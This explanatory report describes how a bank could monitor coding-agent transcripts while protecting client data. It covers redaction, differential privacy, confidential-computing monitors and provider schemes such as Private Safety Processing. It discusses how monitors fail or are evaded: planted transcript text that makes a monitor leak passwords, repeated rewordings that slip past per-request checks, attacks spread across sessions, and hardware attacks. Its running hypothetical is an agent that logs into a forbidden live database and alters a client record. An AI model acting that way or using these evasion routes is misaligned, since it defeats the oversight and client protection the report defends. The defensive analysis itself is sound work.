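Removing a name doesn't hide someone whose circumstances are distinctive. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) used Presidio to remove names and other identifiers from 53 interviews about people's work with AI, then gave the redacted text to AI models that could search the web. Each model identified between 26 and 40 of the 53 people. The researchers had selected these interviews because an earlier attack had identified the speakers, so the rate for ordinary text would be lower.

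The bank might replace a client's name with [CLIENT_1] but leave in the details that it is a shipping company with two ferries and a loan due in March. Anyone who follows the industry could guess the name. The risk is greater if the recipient can compare many transcripts that use the same placeholder.

Heavier rewriting protects identities better, but it removes useful detail. Li and colleagues built a tool that looks for identifying details in each interview and rewrites them. Its main version cut the number of people identified to between 0 and 7. It kept 72% to 76% of the information a researcher would want, compared with 96% for Presidio. That information concerned people's jobs and opinions, so these figures don't measure how much evidence of an agent's misconduct would survive.

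### Summaries of many sessions

Aggregate methods send no individual transcripts. Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) has a model summarise each conversation without private details, then groups similar summaries. It discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and another check removes any description that still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues give an example in which processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

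Clio can reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. Anthropic used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. At the bank, a similar system might show that hundreds of sessions a week open client records during routine debugging, which would be a good reason to change the test data.

It would be poor at finding the five harmful sessions. If they formed their own group, it would probably be removed for falling below the minimum size. If they joined a large group, its description would be something like "fixing database errors", which is true of nearly all the sessions in it. Mistakes are also hard to catch. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial of the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, in which outside researchers saw only categories and percentages. Some of their questions produced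 misleading categories, and nobody could read the conversations to check.

Clio's privacy protection has no mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack that, in tests on a local copy of the system, recovered private medical details from the summaries in up to 65% of cases. An outside audit of the data from Anthropic's trial did not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit did not consider an attacker as capable as theirs.

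### Differential privacy

Differential privacy provides such a guarantee by adding random noise, so that the published result barely depends on any one record. Let D and D′ be two collections of sessions that differ in a single session, let M be the method that produces the published result, and let S be any set of possible results. M is differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

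A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with Harrow Shipping's session included as without it.

The same limit also protects a harmful session. If an alarm uses only the published result and goes off in 1% of weeks without an incident, adding one harmful session to such a week can raise the probability of an alarm to at most 2.7%, whatever the alarm's design. Reaching 90% recall at that false-alarm rate would require an ε of at least 4.5. Some results could then be 90 times as likely with a given session as without it, which is weak protection for the client.

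Several incidents of the same kind are easier to detect than one. If the bank published a weekly count of forbidden logins, with the standard amount of noise for ε = 1, an alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch a week with five forbidden logins about 83% of the time. But the bank would have to know in advance what to count, and it couldn't tell from the alarm which sessions to open.

Tamkin and colleagues considered differential privacy guarantees difficult to apply to Clio's detailed descriptions. In *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), Google researchers found a way to produce written summaries with these guarantees. Their system groups conversations and selects keywords using differentially private methods, and a model then writes the summaries. Google has since used it to study what people ask its image generator to do, according to *How are viral trends different from educational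 and commercial uses* (2026). The method suits this study because the researchers wanted to know what was common.

### Testing what redaction costs

No published work seems to measure how redaction changes a monitor's ability to catch harmful acts. The nearest result is in *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026), where replacing names, email addresses and phone numbers barely changed how well a method could trace text to the agent that wrote it. Unlike a monitor, that method relies on a signal built into the text during generation rather than on the text's meaning.

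Xia and Park measured how redaction affects the agents themselves. On 200 short tasks, four models succeeded 94% to 100% of the time with the original text, but only 2.5% of the time with generic redaction. Simple typed placeholders raised the success rate to between 21% and 39%, and SlotGuard raised it to between 90% and 100%. Redaction may affect a monitor less, because a monitor only has to understand a transcript, not act on it. The results still suggest that the choice of replacement matters a great deal.

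The bank can measure the effect with the 50 planted transcripts it already uses to test its monitor. Each should contain an invented password, client name, balance and pricing rule, for a total of 200 secrets. Some passwords should be split across two lines or sit inside a longer command. In Xia and Park's tests, simple typed placeholders leaked 23.5% of planted credentials for reasons like these, while SlotGuard leaked none.

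The bank runs every version through the same monitor at the same false-positive rate. It then searches the redacted text for the secrets and asks someone with a list of the invented clients to guess which client each transcript is about. The results might look like this.

| Version sent to the monitor (all figures assumed) | Harmful sessions caught, out of 50 | Secrets still readable, out of 200 | Clients identified, out of 50 |
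|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 | 200 | 50 |
| Patterns for passwords only | 45 | 155 | 50 |
| Typed placeholders | 42 | 65 | 12 |
| Generic redaction | 24 | 65 | 9 |
| Metadata only | 15 | 6 | 6 |

In this invented result, typed placeholders and generic redaction use the same detector, so they leave the same secrets readable, but the monitor misses 18 more harmful sessions with generic redaction. Of the 65 secrets still readable, 50 are the pricing rules, which neither method can remove from the code. The bank would choose typed placeholders and withhold the program files, then run the test again to see how many more sessions the monitor misses without them.

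A difference of three sessions out of 50 could be chance. The bank should read the transcripts that the monitor flagged before redaction but not after. If all three involve an upload whose destination the software labelled wrongly, correcting the list of addresses may let the monitor flag them without the bank disclosing anything more.

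## Running the monitor in confidential computing hardware

Redaction removes evidence along with the secrets. Confidential computing is meant to avoid that loss. The monitor reads the complete transcript on another company's server, inside hardware designed to keep even the server's operator from reading it. The bank could send Harrow Shipping's balance unredacted without revealing it to the company running the monitor.

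Before sending anything, the bank has to know what software is running inside that hardware. It finds out through attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the software it has loaded. Apple, Google and Meta already use versions of attestation for consumer AI features. There seems to be no public example of anyone using it to monitor agents.

### One transcript, step by step

Suppose a monitoring company rents a GPU server from a cloud provider and offers to read the bank's transcripts. One transcript records the session in which the agent takes the password from the settings file, logs in to the live database and changes Harrow Shipping's record.

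1. **Protected memory.** The server starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with keys that the server's own operating system never holds. The GPU starts in a matching mode, and data crosses between the two in encrypted form. Inside the GPU the data is readable, but access controls keep the rest of the server out.
2. **Measurement.** As the software loads, the hardware computes a short fingerprint of it, called a measurement. Changing any measured part changes the fingerprint. It should cover the operating system, the monitoring program, the monitor's written instructions and the model. Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ*, from a company that runs AI models in such hardware, describes a system that refuses to load model weights whose fingerprint doesn't match.
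3. **Attestation.** The hardware signs the measurement together with a public key created inside the protected machine. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the GPU's signing key is fused into the chip during manufacture, and software never has access to it.
4. **Key release.** The bank's software traces the signature back to the chip maker and compares the measurement with one the bank has approved. If both checks pass, it encrypts the transcript's decryption key so that only the protected machine can use it. If either fails, it releases nothing.
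5. **Monitoring.** The monitor decrypts the transcript and reads all of it, including the password and the balance. It compares the login with the engineer's instruction not to touch the live database.
6. **Alert.** The monitor sends the bank a session number, a category such as "forbidden database access" and a severity score, then discards the text. A reviewer at the bank opens the original transcript on the bank's own server.

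The monitoring company and the cloud provider handle only encrypted text, though they can see when it arrives and how large it is. The alert doesn't have to quote the transcript, because the bank already has it. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing similarly limits the provider's alerts.

The bank could send all 10,000 transcripts a week instead of the 1,000 that its local filter selects, and use a larger model than it could afford to host. It might still not get the strongest monitor, because a company such as Anthropic would have to agree to run its model inside hardware that the bank can check. Tinfoil can offer gpt-oss-120b because OpenAI published the weights. The arrangement leaves the rest of the bank's inventory unchanged, including what the coding agent sends to Anthropic.

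### What outsiders can verify in existing systems

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 to handle Apple Intelligence requests that need a larger model than a phone can run (Apple, *Private Cloud Compute*). Apple promises to publish the software of every production version and to list each version in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed (quoted in Willison, 2024). A user's device sends data only to servers that attest to running a listed version, so researchers can examine the software that handles the data.

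Users still have to trust Apple's hardware. Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, objects in *PCC* (2024) that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, so attestation gives users only limited guarantees. A company that controls both the service and the attestation keys could, in principle, sign a false statement about itself.

WhatsApp's Private Processing divides that responsibility. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a session in which the user's device checks the server's measurement against a third party's ledger, then encrypts the request with a temporary key that Meta can't access. The servers use AMD processors, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*, so AMD vouches for the processor instead of Meta. WhatsApp uses the system to summarise messages and for private chats with Meta's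 assistant.

Google's Private AI Compute, released in November 2025, gives outsiders less to check. In *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), Google promises that no administrator can read user data, even in an emergency, and that data stays inside the system by default. But Google verifies the attestations with its own service, which gives each approved server a secret key. The user's phone only checks that the server has this key. Google publishes fingerprints of the server programs and plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence later. For now, much of the independent assurance comes from a review by NCC Group (2025), another security consultancy. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review, but it did not cover the AMD-based confidential computing platform.

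These three systems show that a model can check content inside protected hardware. NCC Group's reviews covered the AI safety modules in Google's system and a second model that guards the output of WhatsApp's message summaries. None of the three systems monitors agents. Google's, for example, provides suggestions on Pixel phones and summarises recordings, according to Google's *Private AI Compute*.

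Tinfoil's chat service is closer to what the bank needs. Since at least September 2026, safeguard models inside the protected hardware have checked the chatbot's responses against part of the company's usage policy. Only a violation flag and a conversation number leave the hardware, while the category of violation stays inside. However, these checks don't cover Tinfoil's API, which a company would normally connect its own agents to. In November 2026 Tinfoil also launched Bunkers, protected machines in which customers can run AI agents while keeping credentials out of the agents' reach. The bank would assemble its monitor from parts that exist separately.

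### Speed and cost

In confidential mode, calculations inside the GPU run at almost full speed, but communication is slower because all instructions and data passing between the processor and the GPU go through an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that each instruction sent to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. This delay can slow software a lot if it sends hundreds of small instructions for every word of output, but hardly at all if it bundles them.

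The table shows how much throughput (the amount of text processed per second) drops in confidential mode. The other measurements come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026), *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), and NVIDIA. NVIDIA's B200 and B300 chips belong to its Blackwell generation, which is newer than its H100.

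| Chip and model | Workload | Throughput lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, Mistral-7B | 10 requests a second | 15% | Wang and colleagues |
| H100, Qwen3-30B | 5 requests a second | 17% | Wang and colleagues |
| B200, Qwen3-8B | Standard software, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34% to 39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | 32,000 tokens in, 256 out | 14.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
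| Eight B200s, Qwen3.5-397B | 32,000 tokens in, 256 out | 1.9% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300, Gemma 4 31B | 8,192 tokens in, 512 out | 11% | Verma and Drean |
| B300, Qwen3.5-397B | 8,192 tokens in, 1,024 out | 1% to 3.6% | NVIDIA |
| B300, GPT-OSS-120B | 1.19 requests a second | 1.1% | Yin and Wang |
| B300, four other models | Generating text under heavier load | 13% to 28% | Yin and Wang |

Wang and colleagues divide the difference in speed by the slower speed, which gives 17.7% and 21.1%. These figures are the extra capacity a deployer would need to make up the loss. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity as a starting point.

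A monitor reads a long transcript and writes a short verdict, so the two rows with 32,000 tokens in and 256 out are the closest match. Their results differ mainly because of how the work was divided among the GPUs. With MiniMax-M2.7, the GPUs constantly exchanged partial results over encrypted links, while the Qwen3.5-397B setup avoided most of that traffic. The software matters as much as the chip. Asad and Grunseid measured a typical loss of about 1% for a 72-billion-parameter model on a single B200, using software patches designed for confidential mode.

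If the monitor reads sessions after they end, even a 20% loss of speed would hardly matter to the bank. At about 250 sessions an hour, one ends roughly every 14 seconds. Assuming a server normally takes eight seconds to judge a session, it would take ten in confidential mode. It would still keep up, so the bank would pay for the same server either way.

The slowdown could be more of a problem for live checks, because an engineer is waiting and the server may handle only one or two requests at a time. In Verma and Drean's worst case, the delay between output tokens rose by 118%. That test ran Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s, with one short request at a time and software that had not been adapted for confidential mode. The bank might therefore keep its live checks on its own machines and use the protected server to check whole sessions.

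Workshop Labs has reported an overhead of under 10%. The figure probably comes from training, since Verma and Drean, who work at Tinfoil, mention working with Workshop Labs to measure the training of Kimi K2-Thinking. It isn't a good guide to a monitor's overhead. Other training results are higher. Verma and Drean lost 18% to 32% of throughput in four training runs, and Asad and Grunseid estimate an overhead of 10% to 13% on eight GPUs.

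### What attestation does not prove

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show whether it works well or is secure. A monitor that misses four of the bank's five harmful sessions would still pass, as would a program with a bug that writes passwords to an unprotected log. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, says that a server's operator can't read a user's chats, provided the user runs or inspects the software that manages the protected machine. The bank, or an auditor it trusts, therefore has to read the source code, build the program and confirm that the result has the attested measurement. The bank then has to run its 50 planted transcripts through the monitor to find out how well it works.

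Alerts can also leak information. If the alert format allows eight categories and four levels of severity, each alert carries at most 5 bits of information, too little to contain a random 12-character password, which would take about 72 bits. A free-text explanation could contain the whole password, and text planted in a transcript might cause the monitor to include it. Fixed categories are safer, and the reviewer can find the details in the original transcript.

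Yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if the operator can keep changing the question. An operator who could edit the monitor's instructions might tell it to flag every session that mentions Harrow Shipping. With 20 yes-or-no questions about the same transcript, the operator could identify the client's balance from among about a million possible values. The measurement should therefore include the instructions, and the monitor should judge each transcript only once. NCC Group's review of WhatsApp's system covered public proofs of both the software and the prompts given to the models.

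Anyone watching the network can also learn which sessions the monitor flagged if it replies only when it finds something. To prevent this, the monitor could send the bank an encrypted reply of the same size for every session. Tinfoil pads its responses for a similar reason.

### Attacks on the hardware

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on the protected memory of Intel and AMD processors. All three require physical access to the server, but the equipment costs only about $50 to $1,000. TEE.fail worked on current servers and recovered keys used to sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker could make an unprotected machine appear protected, and the bank's software would send it the transcripts. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

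StackWarp, which researchers disclosed in January 2026, exploited a flaw in AMD processors that let someone in control of the server interfere with a protected virtual machine without physical access. AMD released updates, and attestation also reports the processor's firmware version, so the bank can refuse servers that lack the fix for a flaw like this. Such updates do not stop someone from attaching equipment to the memory.

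The bank therefore needs to know who has physical access to the server. If the monitoring company rents the server from a large cloud provider, the monitoring company's staff probably don't have access, and a physical attack would need help from someone inside the data centre. If the company keeps the server in its own office, attestation gives the bank much less protection from that company.

Apple and Google also try to make it impossible to tell which server will handle a particular person's request. Google sends requests through relays run by other companies, which hide the user's network address. Trail of Bits points out that Apple's version also reduces the harm from hardware that leaks data, since an attacker who breaks into one server can't choose whose data to get. The bank would lack this defence, because a server that reads only the bank's transcripts is an obvious target for anyone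 who wants the bank's data.

### Boundaries, appeals, incidents and updates

OpenAI has acknowledged that this kind of system is difficult to operate. In the 2026 USENIX Security talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argued that confidential computing hardware can support strong safety checks without routine human access to data. The talk's abstract lists several challenges without going into detail, including trust boundaries, appeals, incidents and software updates, each of which would affect the bank.

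Data loses its protection when it leaves the hardware. Tinfoil warns that its optional web search sends queries to outside companies, so the bank's monitor should have no search tool and no general internet access. Protection can also be incomplete inside the server. A large monitor may need several GPUs, and on the B300 servers that Yin and Wang tested, the cloud operator's software managed the connections between them. The customer could use attestation to verify the processor and GPUs, but not that software.

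**Appeals.** If an engineer says that a manager had approved the database login, the bank's reviewers can check the transcript. An appeal is harder when a provider runs the monitor and suspects the customer. The provider has the flag but not the transcript, so the customer may have to disclose the session to contest the flag. The provider also needs to know that the customer has sent the right transcript and hasn't edited it. The monitor could include a fingerprint of the flagged transcript in its alert, and the provider could compare it with the fingerprint of the transcript it receives.

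**Incidents.** Suppose a malicious web page misleads agents at a dozen of the monitoring company's customers at once. The company might notice a rise in flags, but it couldn't read the page's text or warn others what to look for until a customer sent a copy. An emergency override would let the company's staff read the transcripts, but the bank would then have to trust everyone who could use it. Google's design has no override. The bank can accept this more easily than Google's users might, because it has its own copies of everything the monitor reads.

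**Updates.** Every change to the monitor's model or instructions produces a new measurement. The bank can approve each version itself after running its planted transcripts, but urgent security fixes will then wait for the bank. Accepting any version that the company has published in a public log is quicker, but a harmful version might read a week of transcripts before anyone notices it. Meta's white paper on Private Processing defines code integrity as protection against changes by unauthorised parties, so an authorised update could still make the monitor worse. It would make sense for the bank itself to approve changes to the model and instructions, and to give security fixes a faster route with a second reviewer.

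Updates are harder still if the monitor keeps a history so it can link sessions. A new version can't read the old version's encrypted records until the bank releases the key. If the bank refuses an update, it keeps the history, but the old version's flaws go unfixed.

### Debugging a monitor that nobody can look into

When a program misbehaves, engineers usually pause it, trace what it is doing or look at the input that caused the problem. Protected hardware blocks much of this because a tool that shows engineers the program's memory would also show them the transcripts. According to a paper on confidential inference from Anthropic, the hardware disables breakpoints, traces and counters. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's detailed GPU profiling and timing tools are also disabled in confidential mode to prevent leaks.

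A monitor that fails without anyone noticing is more dangerous than a slow one. After an update, the bank's monitor might start refusing to judge transcripts with security content, as one model did in *Telling FIBS*. The operator would see fewer alerts and couldn't tell whether the agents were behaving better or the monitor had stopped working.

The monitor could reveal this by reporting how many transcripts it received, judged and refused each day, without identifying them. Google's system goes further by applying differential privacy to some of its statistics. The bank's planted transcripts would also help.

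To find the cause, engineers need a copy of the monitor that they can inspect. They can run the same software on an ordinary machine with invented transcripts, and outsiders can do something similar with Apple's system because Apple publishes its software. Meta has worked on the problem in live systems. In a June talk about running Private Processing, Hui (2026) listed debugging protected machines in production and a "Virtual Research Environment" among the topics.

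If the monitor misses the forbidden login, the bank, unlike a consumer service, can replay the original transcript through a copy of the monitor on its own hardware, with debugging on. It can then send the monitoring company a description of the fault without the client data. The bank can do this only if the company is willing to share the model and code. The debugging copy would have a different attestation from the live monitor, so the bank's software wouldn't send it real transcripts by mistake.

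### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it, would avoid the need to trust the hardware with readable text. The bank would encrypt a transcript, and the monitoring company would run its model on the encrypted text and return an encrypted verdict that only the bank could decrypt. Someone with physical access to the server could not read the transcript or the verdict from its memory. The bank would still need some other way to confirm that the company had run the right model.

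The obstacle to computing on encrypted text is speed. Anthropic's paper concludes that the method isn't mature enough for AI models at the scale and performance they need. In *THOR* (2024), Moon and colleagues ran BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, on 128 tokens of encrypted text, which took about ten minutes on one data-centre GPU. If the time grew only in proportion to length, an assumed transcript of 50,000 tokens would take about 65 hours.

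Newer methods are faster, but still much slower than protected hardware. Even with a thousandfold improvement, the bank's 10,000 weekly transcripts would need about 650 hours of GPU time, and BERT-base is far too weak to judge whether an agent exceeded its instructions. Protected hardware can run a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, and in the better-tuned tests the protection slowed the model by only a few per cent.

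## Monitoring by the provider when it may not keep the data

A bank that uses a hosted model already sends the provider nearly everything a monitor needs to read. The provider can check that text for misuse without adding a recipient to the bank's inventory. But under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider may not keep the text after it responds, and some misuse can be detected only by comparing requests made days apart. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each built a system to address this problem by keeping the text in storage that the customer controls, where the provider's software reads it.

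### What zero data retention covers

Customers have to apply for zero data retention (ZDR), and the details vary by product. OpenAI offers approved API customers two versions. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps prompts and responses out of the abuse-monitoring logs, but applications can still save responses on OpenAI's servers. Zero Data Retention does the same and also overrides any request to save a response. With either version, the customer becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies. Personal ChatGPT plans have never had ZDR, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out.

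A customer that runs Claude Code through Anthropic's API needs one zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement, and a customer on the Enterprise plan needs a separate one that Anthropic has to switch on. If the customer later creates a second organisation under the same account, ZDR doesn't carry over to it.

The promise also covers only certain features. At OpenAI, uploaded files, batch jobs and hosted agents can all leave stored data behind even with ZDR on. Anthropic stores batch jobs for 29 days and data from its code-execution tool for up to 30. It warns customers on its older form of ZDR, now called Legacy ZDR, not to rely on the API to block features that ZDR doesn't cover. If an engineer at the bank submits a thousand tests as a batch job, the request succeeds and Anthropic stores the contents under its ordinary rules. Even with covered features, OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate calculations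 from a prompt on its GPU machines for up to 24 hours to avoid repeating them.

The companies differ more in what they keep when they suspect misuse. Under ZDR, Anthropic can still store inputs and outputs when needed to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it keeps its safety classifiers' results. The two-year limit for flagged text also applies. So if a ZDR customer's security engineer triggers a flag, Anthropic could store that session for longer than an ordinary customer's unflagged session.

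OpenAI's standing exception is narrower. OpenAI scans images and files when a customer submits them, and if a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material, it keeps the image for a person to review. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent cases, so no retention setting turns the exception off. Classifiers make mistakes, so a reviewer could occasionally see a harmless family photograph. The exception should almost never affect a coding agent, but a bank that uses the same account to process insurance claims with photographs should mention it in its privacy assessment.

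### What a check on one request can't see

Under ZDR, providers ran safety checks on each request separately. Suppose a check stops 99% of forbidden requests, and an attacker sends 300 rewordings of one request. If each rewording had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one would get through about 95% of the time. The outcomes would actually be somewhat correlated, so the true figure is probably lower, but repeated attempts clearly help the attacker.

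A provider could notice this attack without storing any prompts. Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results under ZDR, and hundreds of blocked requests from one account in an hour would stand out. The results are much less useful when no request looks bad enough to block. The Next Web gives the example of requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. Stolen credentials are hard to spot for a similar reason.

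OpenAI also mentions agents that continue after the user has told them to stop. This is a weaker reason to store data from coding agents, because each request usually includes the earlier conversation. The serious gap is in monitoring across sessions and accounts, where a standard monitor missed most of Brown and colleagues' distributed attacks.

Linking requests across accounts gave only a modest improvement in their main experiment, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic announced a comparable figure for its own system. Both systems plausibly catch attacks that the older checks miss, but customers can't yet tell from the announcements how many.

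### From a 30-day rule to storage held by customers

Anthropic's first answer was to require storage. From 9 June 2026, a customer with ZDR could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 only if it let Anthropic keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. A request to Fable 5 from an organisation that hadn't agreed returned an error. A customer could turn storage on for one workspace, a subdivision of its account, and keep ZDR in the others. At the bank, that would have let the payments team use Fable 5 on public code while the fee program stayed with an older model.

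Anthropic says customers generally accepted the reason for the rule, but many found it hard to accommodate. A company that starts storing its data with another supplier may have to notify all its own customers, change contracts and extend its audits to that supplier, even if nobody at Anthropic ever opens a transcript.

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on 19 August and remarked, without naming Anthropic, that some recent models had come with storage requirements that conflict with many organisations' obligations. On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), alongside Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, describes the announcement as backing away after pushback from enterprises. OpenAI began rolling PSP out on 22 September. EFS was in public beta by late November, when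 Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

The word "drops" overstates the change. The Stack reported that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but can now store it in their own cloud accounts. The same rule applies to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the latest models in the series.

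Anthropic made one exception. It promised eligible customers ordinary ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1 until EFS was ready, which left these customers without monitoring across requests for some weeks or months. Anthropic had called such monitoring essential, so it presumably judged that large, known companies were unlikely to misuse the models in the meantime. That judgement is reasonable for the companies themselves, but it doesn't address stolen credentials, which Anthropic gave as a reason for the 30-day rule.

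### One flagged session under Private Safety Processing

Suppose a thief steals an engineer's access token and uses the bank's account on three nights. In the first session, the agent lists the programs that use the customer database. In the second, it explains how those programs log in. In the third, it takes the password from the settings file, logs in to the live database and copies Harrow Shipping's record. Assume for now that the bank's agents run on an OpenAI model, with ZDR and PSP.

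**Selection.** PSP stores a prompt and response if a safety classifier refers them or a sampling policy picks them, according to the consultancy Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. This seems to be the fullest public summary of OpenAI's implementation guide from outside OpenAI. The classifier would probably refer the third session. The first two look like ordinary maintenance, so PSP may be able to connect them to the third only if the sampling policy picked them.

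A small sample of requests can still cover a large share of sessions, because an agent makes many requests in each one. A random 10% sample of requests would include at least one from about 99% of sessions with 46 requests, and a 1% sample would include at least one from about 37%. The 10% and 1% rates are assumptions, and the bank should ask OpenAI for the actual rate, which determines how well PSP can link sessions and how much client data is stored.

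**Storage and keys.** PSP encrypts the selected text and writes it to the bank's storage on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, where it expires after 30 days. The bank isn't allowed to set its storage to delete the records sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to each record, but no copy. If the bank turns on customer-managed keys, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt a record. This suggests that OpenAI's key alone could decrypt records when the setting is off, so the bank should turn it on.

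**Reading.** OpenAI's automated systems read related records together, so by now they could find that the same account mapped the database, learned how to log in and then logged in at three in the morning. The announcement doesn't name the models that do this, or explain where the decrypted text is held while they work and for how long. The bank's security team should look for these details first in the technical white paper OpenAI has since published on PSP.

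The bank receives the full alert. OpenAI sees only a category and a severity, such as "cyber misuse, high", and does not see Harrow Shipping's balance.

**Action.** The bank can revoke the token and check its database logs. OpenAI can use the category and severity to decide whether to act against the account. If it restricts the bank's access by mistake, the bank can appeal and choose which parts of the session to show. The bank is much better placed to act in this case because it can ask the engineer whether she was working at three in the morning.

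### The same session under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Suppose the bank's engineers use Claude Code with Fable 5.2, and the bank has turned on EFS. The checks on individual requests still run, and EFS also looks for patterns across requests.

The bank's prompts and responses go to the bank's own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. Automated systems then analyse a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't say how long the window is or whether it includes every request.

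When the software detects a pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The bank's security team can collect the case from its storage or through an API, and feed it into the system it uses for other security alerts. A case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to open the stored session to find out what the thief copied.

EFS can also flag agents that go beyond their users' intentions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. The agent that corrects Harrow Shipping's record by hand might therefore trigger a case. The bank can't count on this, because that agent uses a valid password rather than exploiting a flaw, and only the engineer's instruction makes the login wrong. The bank should warn Anthropic that it will run its planted transcripts under EFS, then run them before it relaxes any monitor of its own.

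EFS has three controls that customers can turn on separately: customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review. Anthropic's staff may still be able to review data that a bank has moved to its own storage, so the bank should confirm all three settings.

With EFS on, Anthropic's API rejects new batch jobs and its hosted agent service doesn't run sessions. On models that the 30-day rule covers, using a customer-managed key also turns off structured outputs, which force a model's answer into a fixed format. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage, reads and data transfer. If EFS stored each of the bank's assumed 456,000 weekly requests at 250 KB, it would hold about 490 GB after 30 days, and storing that much is a small expense for a bank.

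It is unclear whether Anthropic may keep data from flagged sessions under EFS. Anthropic warns that "even with ZDR or HIPAA arrangements in place" it may keep a flagged session's inputs and outputs for up to two years (HIPAA is the US health privacy law). EFS is a form of ZDR, so read literally, the warning covers it. But this seems to conflict with Pogorelec's account, in which Anthropic keeps no copy after the transfer. The warning may predate EFS, or it may apply only to flags from checks on single requests. The bank needs a written answer because the flagged sessions are the ones most likely to contain a live password and a client's record.

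### When a cloud company runs the safeguards

Many companies use Claude through a cloud company instead of buying it from Anthropic, and this can change who reads the text. On Amazon Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company operates the safeguards, and all the data stays in its environment. The cloud company is also the data processor, the legal term for the party that handles data on the customer's behalf. A bank using Bedrock would list Amazon in its inventory as the company whose software reads its transcripts.

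The product names are easy to confuse. Amazon's customers can also buy Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic is the data processor. Google Cloud offers one version that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages. The bank should check its contract to see which product it has. Microsoft's platform, Foundry, didn't support EFS when the beta opened, although Anthropic had announced that it would.

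A cloud company may be the easier choice for a bank that already keeps its client records with that company, since no new party gets the data. But misuse can spread over several services. If the thief used Bedrock on the first two nights and Anthropic's own API on the third, two companies would each hold part of the pattern. The public descriptions of EFS don't explain whether the companies would share signals then.

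Customer-controlled encryption keys also protect less here than the name implies. If the bank keeps its records in Amazon's storage, its keys in Amazon's key service and its model on Bedrock, it depends on Amazon for all three. Many banks already accept that dependence for other data, but they should recognise that this is the same dependence.

### The tiers compared

OpenAI can impose two further tiers on a customer. Under **Private Retention with PSP**, formerly called Eyes Off, OpenAI makes a model ineligible for ZDR for a specific customer. It keeps encrypted logs of that customer's content on infrastructure it manages, but no person reviews them unless the law requires it. Under **Safety Retention**, OpenAI may store content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it. OpenAI uses this tier only when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must notify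 the customer in writing before applying either tier.

| Arrangement | Text the provider's systems store | Where the text is | Whether the provider's staff can read it | Who gets the alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ordinary retention | Prompts and responses, usually for up to 30 days | OpenAI | Not ruled out | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, ZDR | None | Nowhere | No | OpenAI, as a limited signal |
| OpenAI, ZDR with PSP | Referred and sampled requests, for 30 days | The customer's cloud storage | No | The customer in full; OpenAI sees category and severity |
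| OpenAI, Private Retention with PSP | Flagged and sampled requests | OpenAI, encrypted | Only if the law requires it | OpenAI, as a limited signal; ask what the customer gets |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | Flagged requests | Ask OpenAI | Yes | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, 30-day rule | All prompts and outputs, longer if flagged | Anthropic, or the cloud company | A few approved reviewers | Anthropic |
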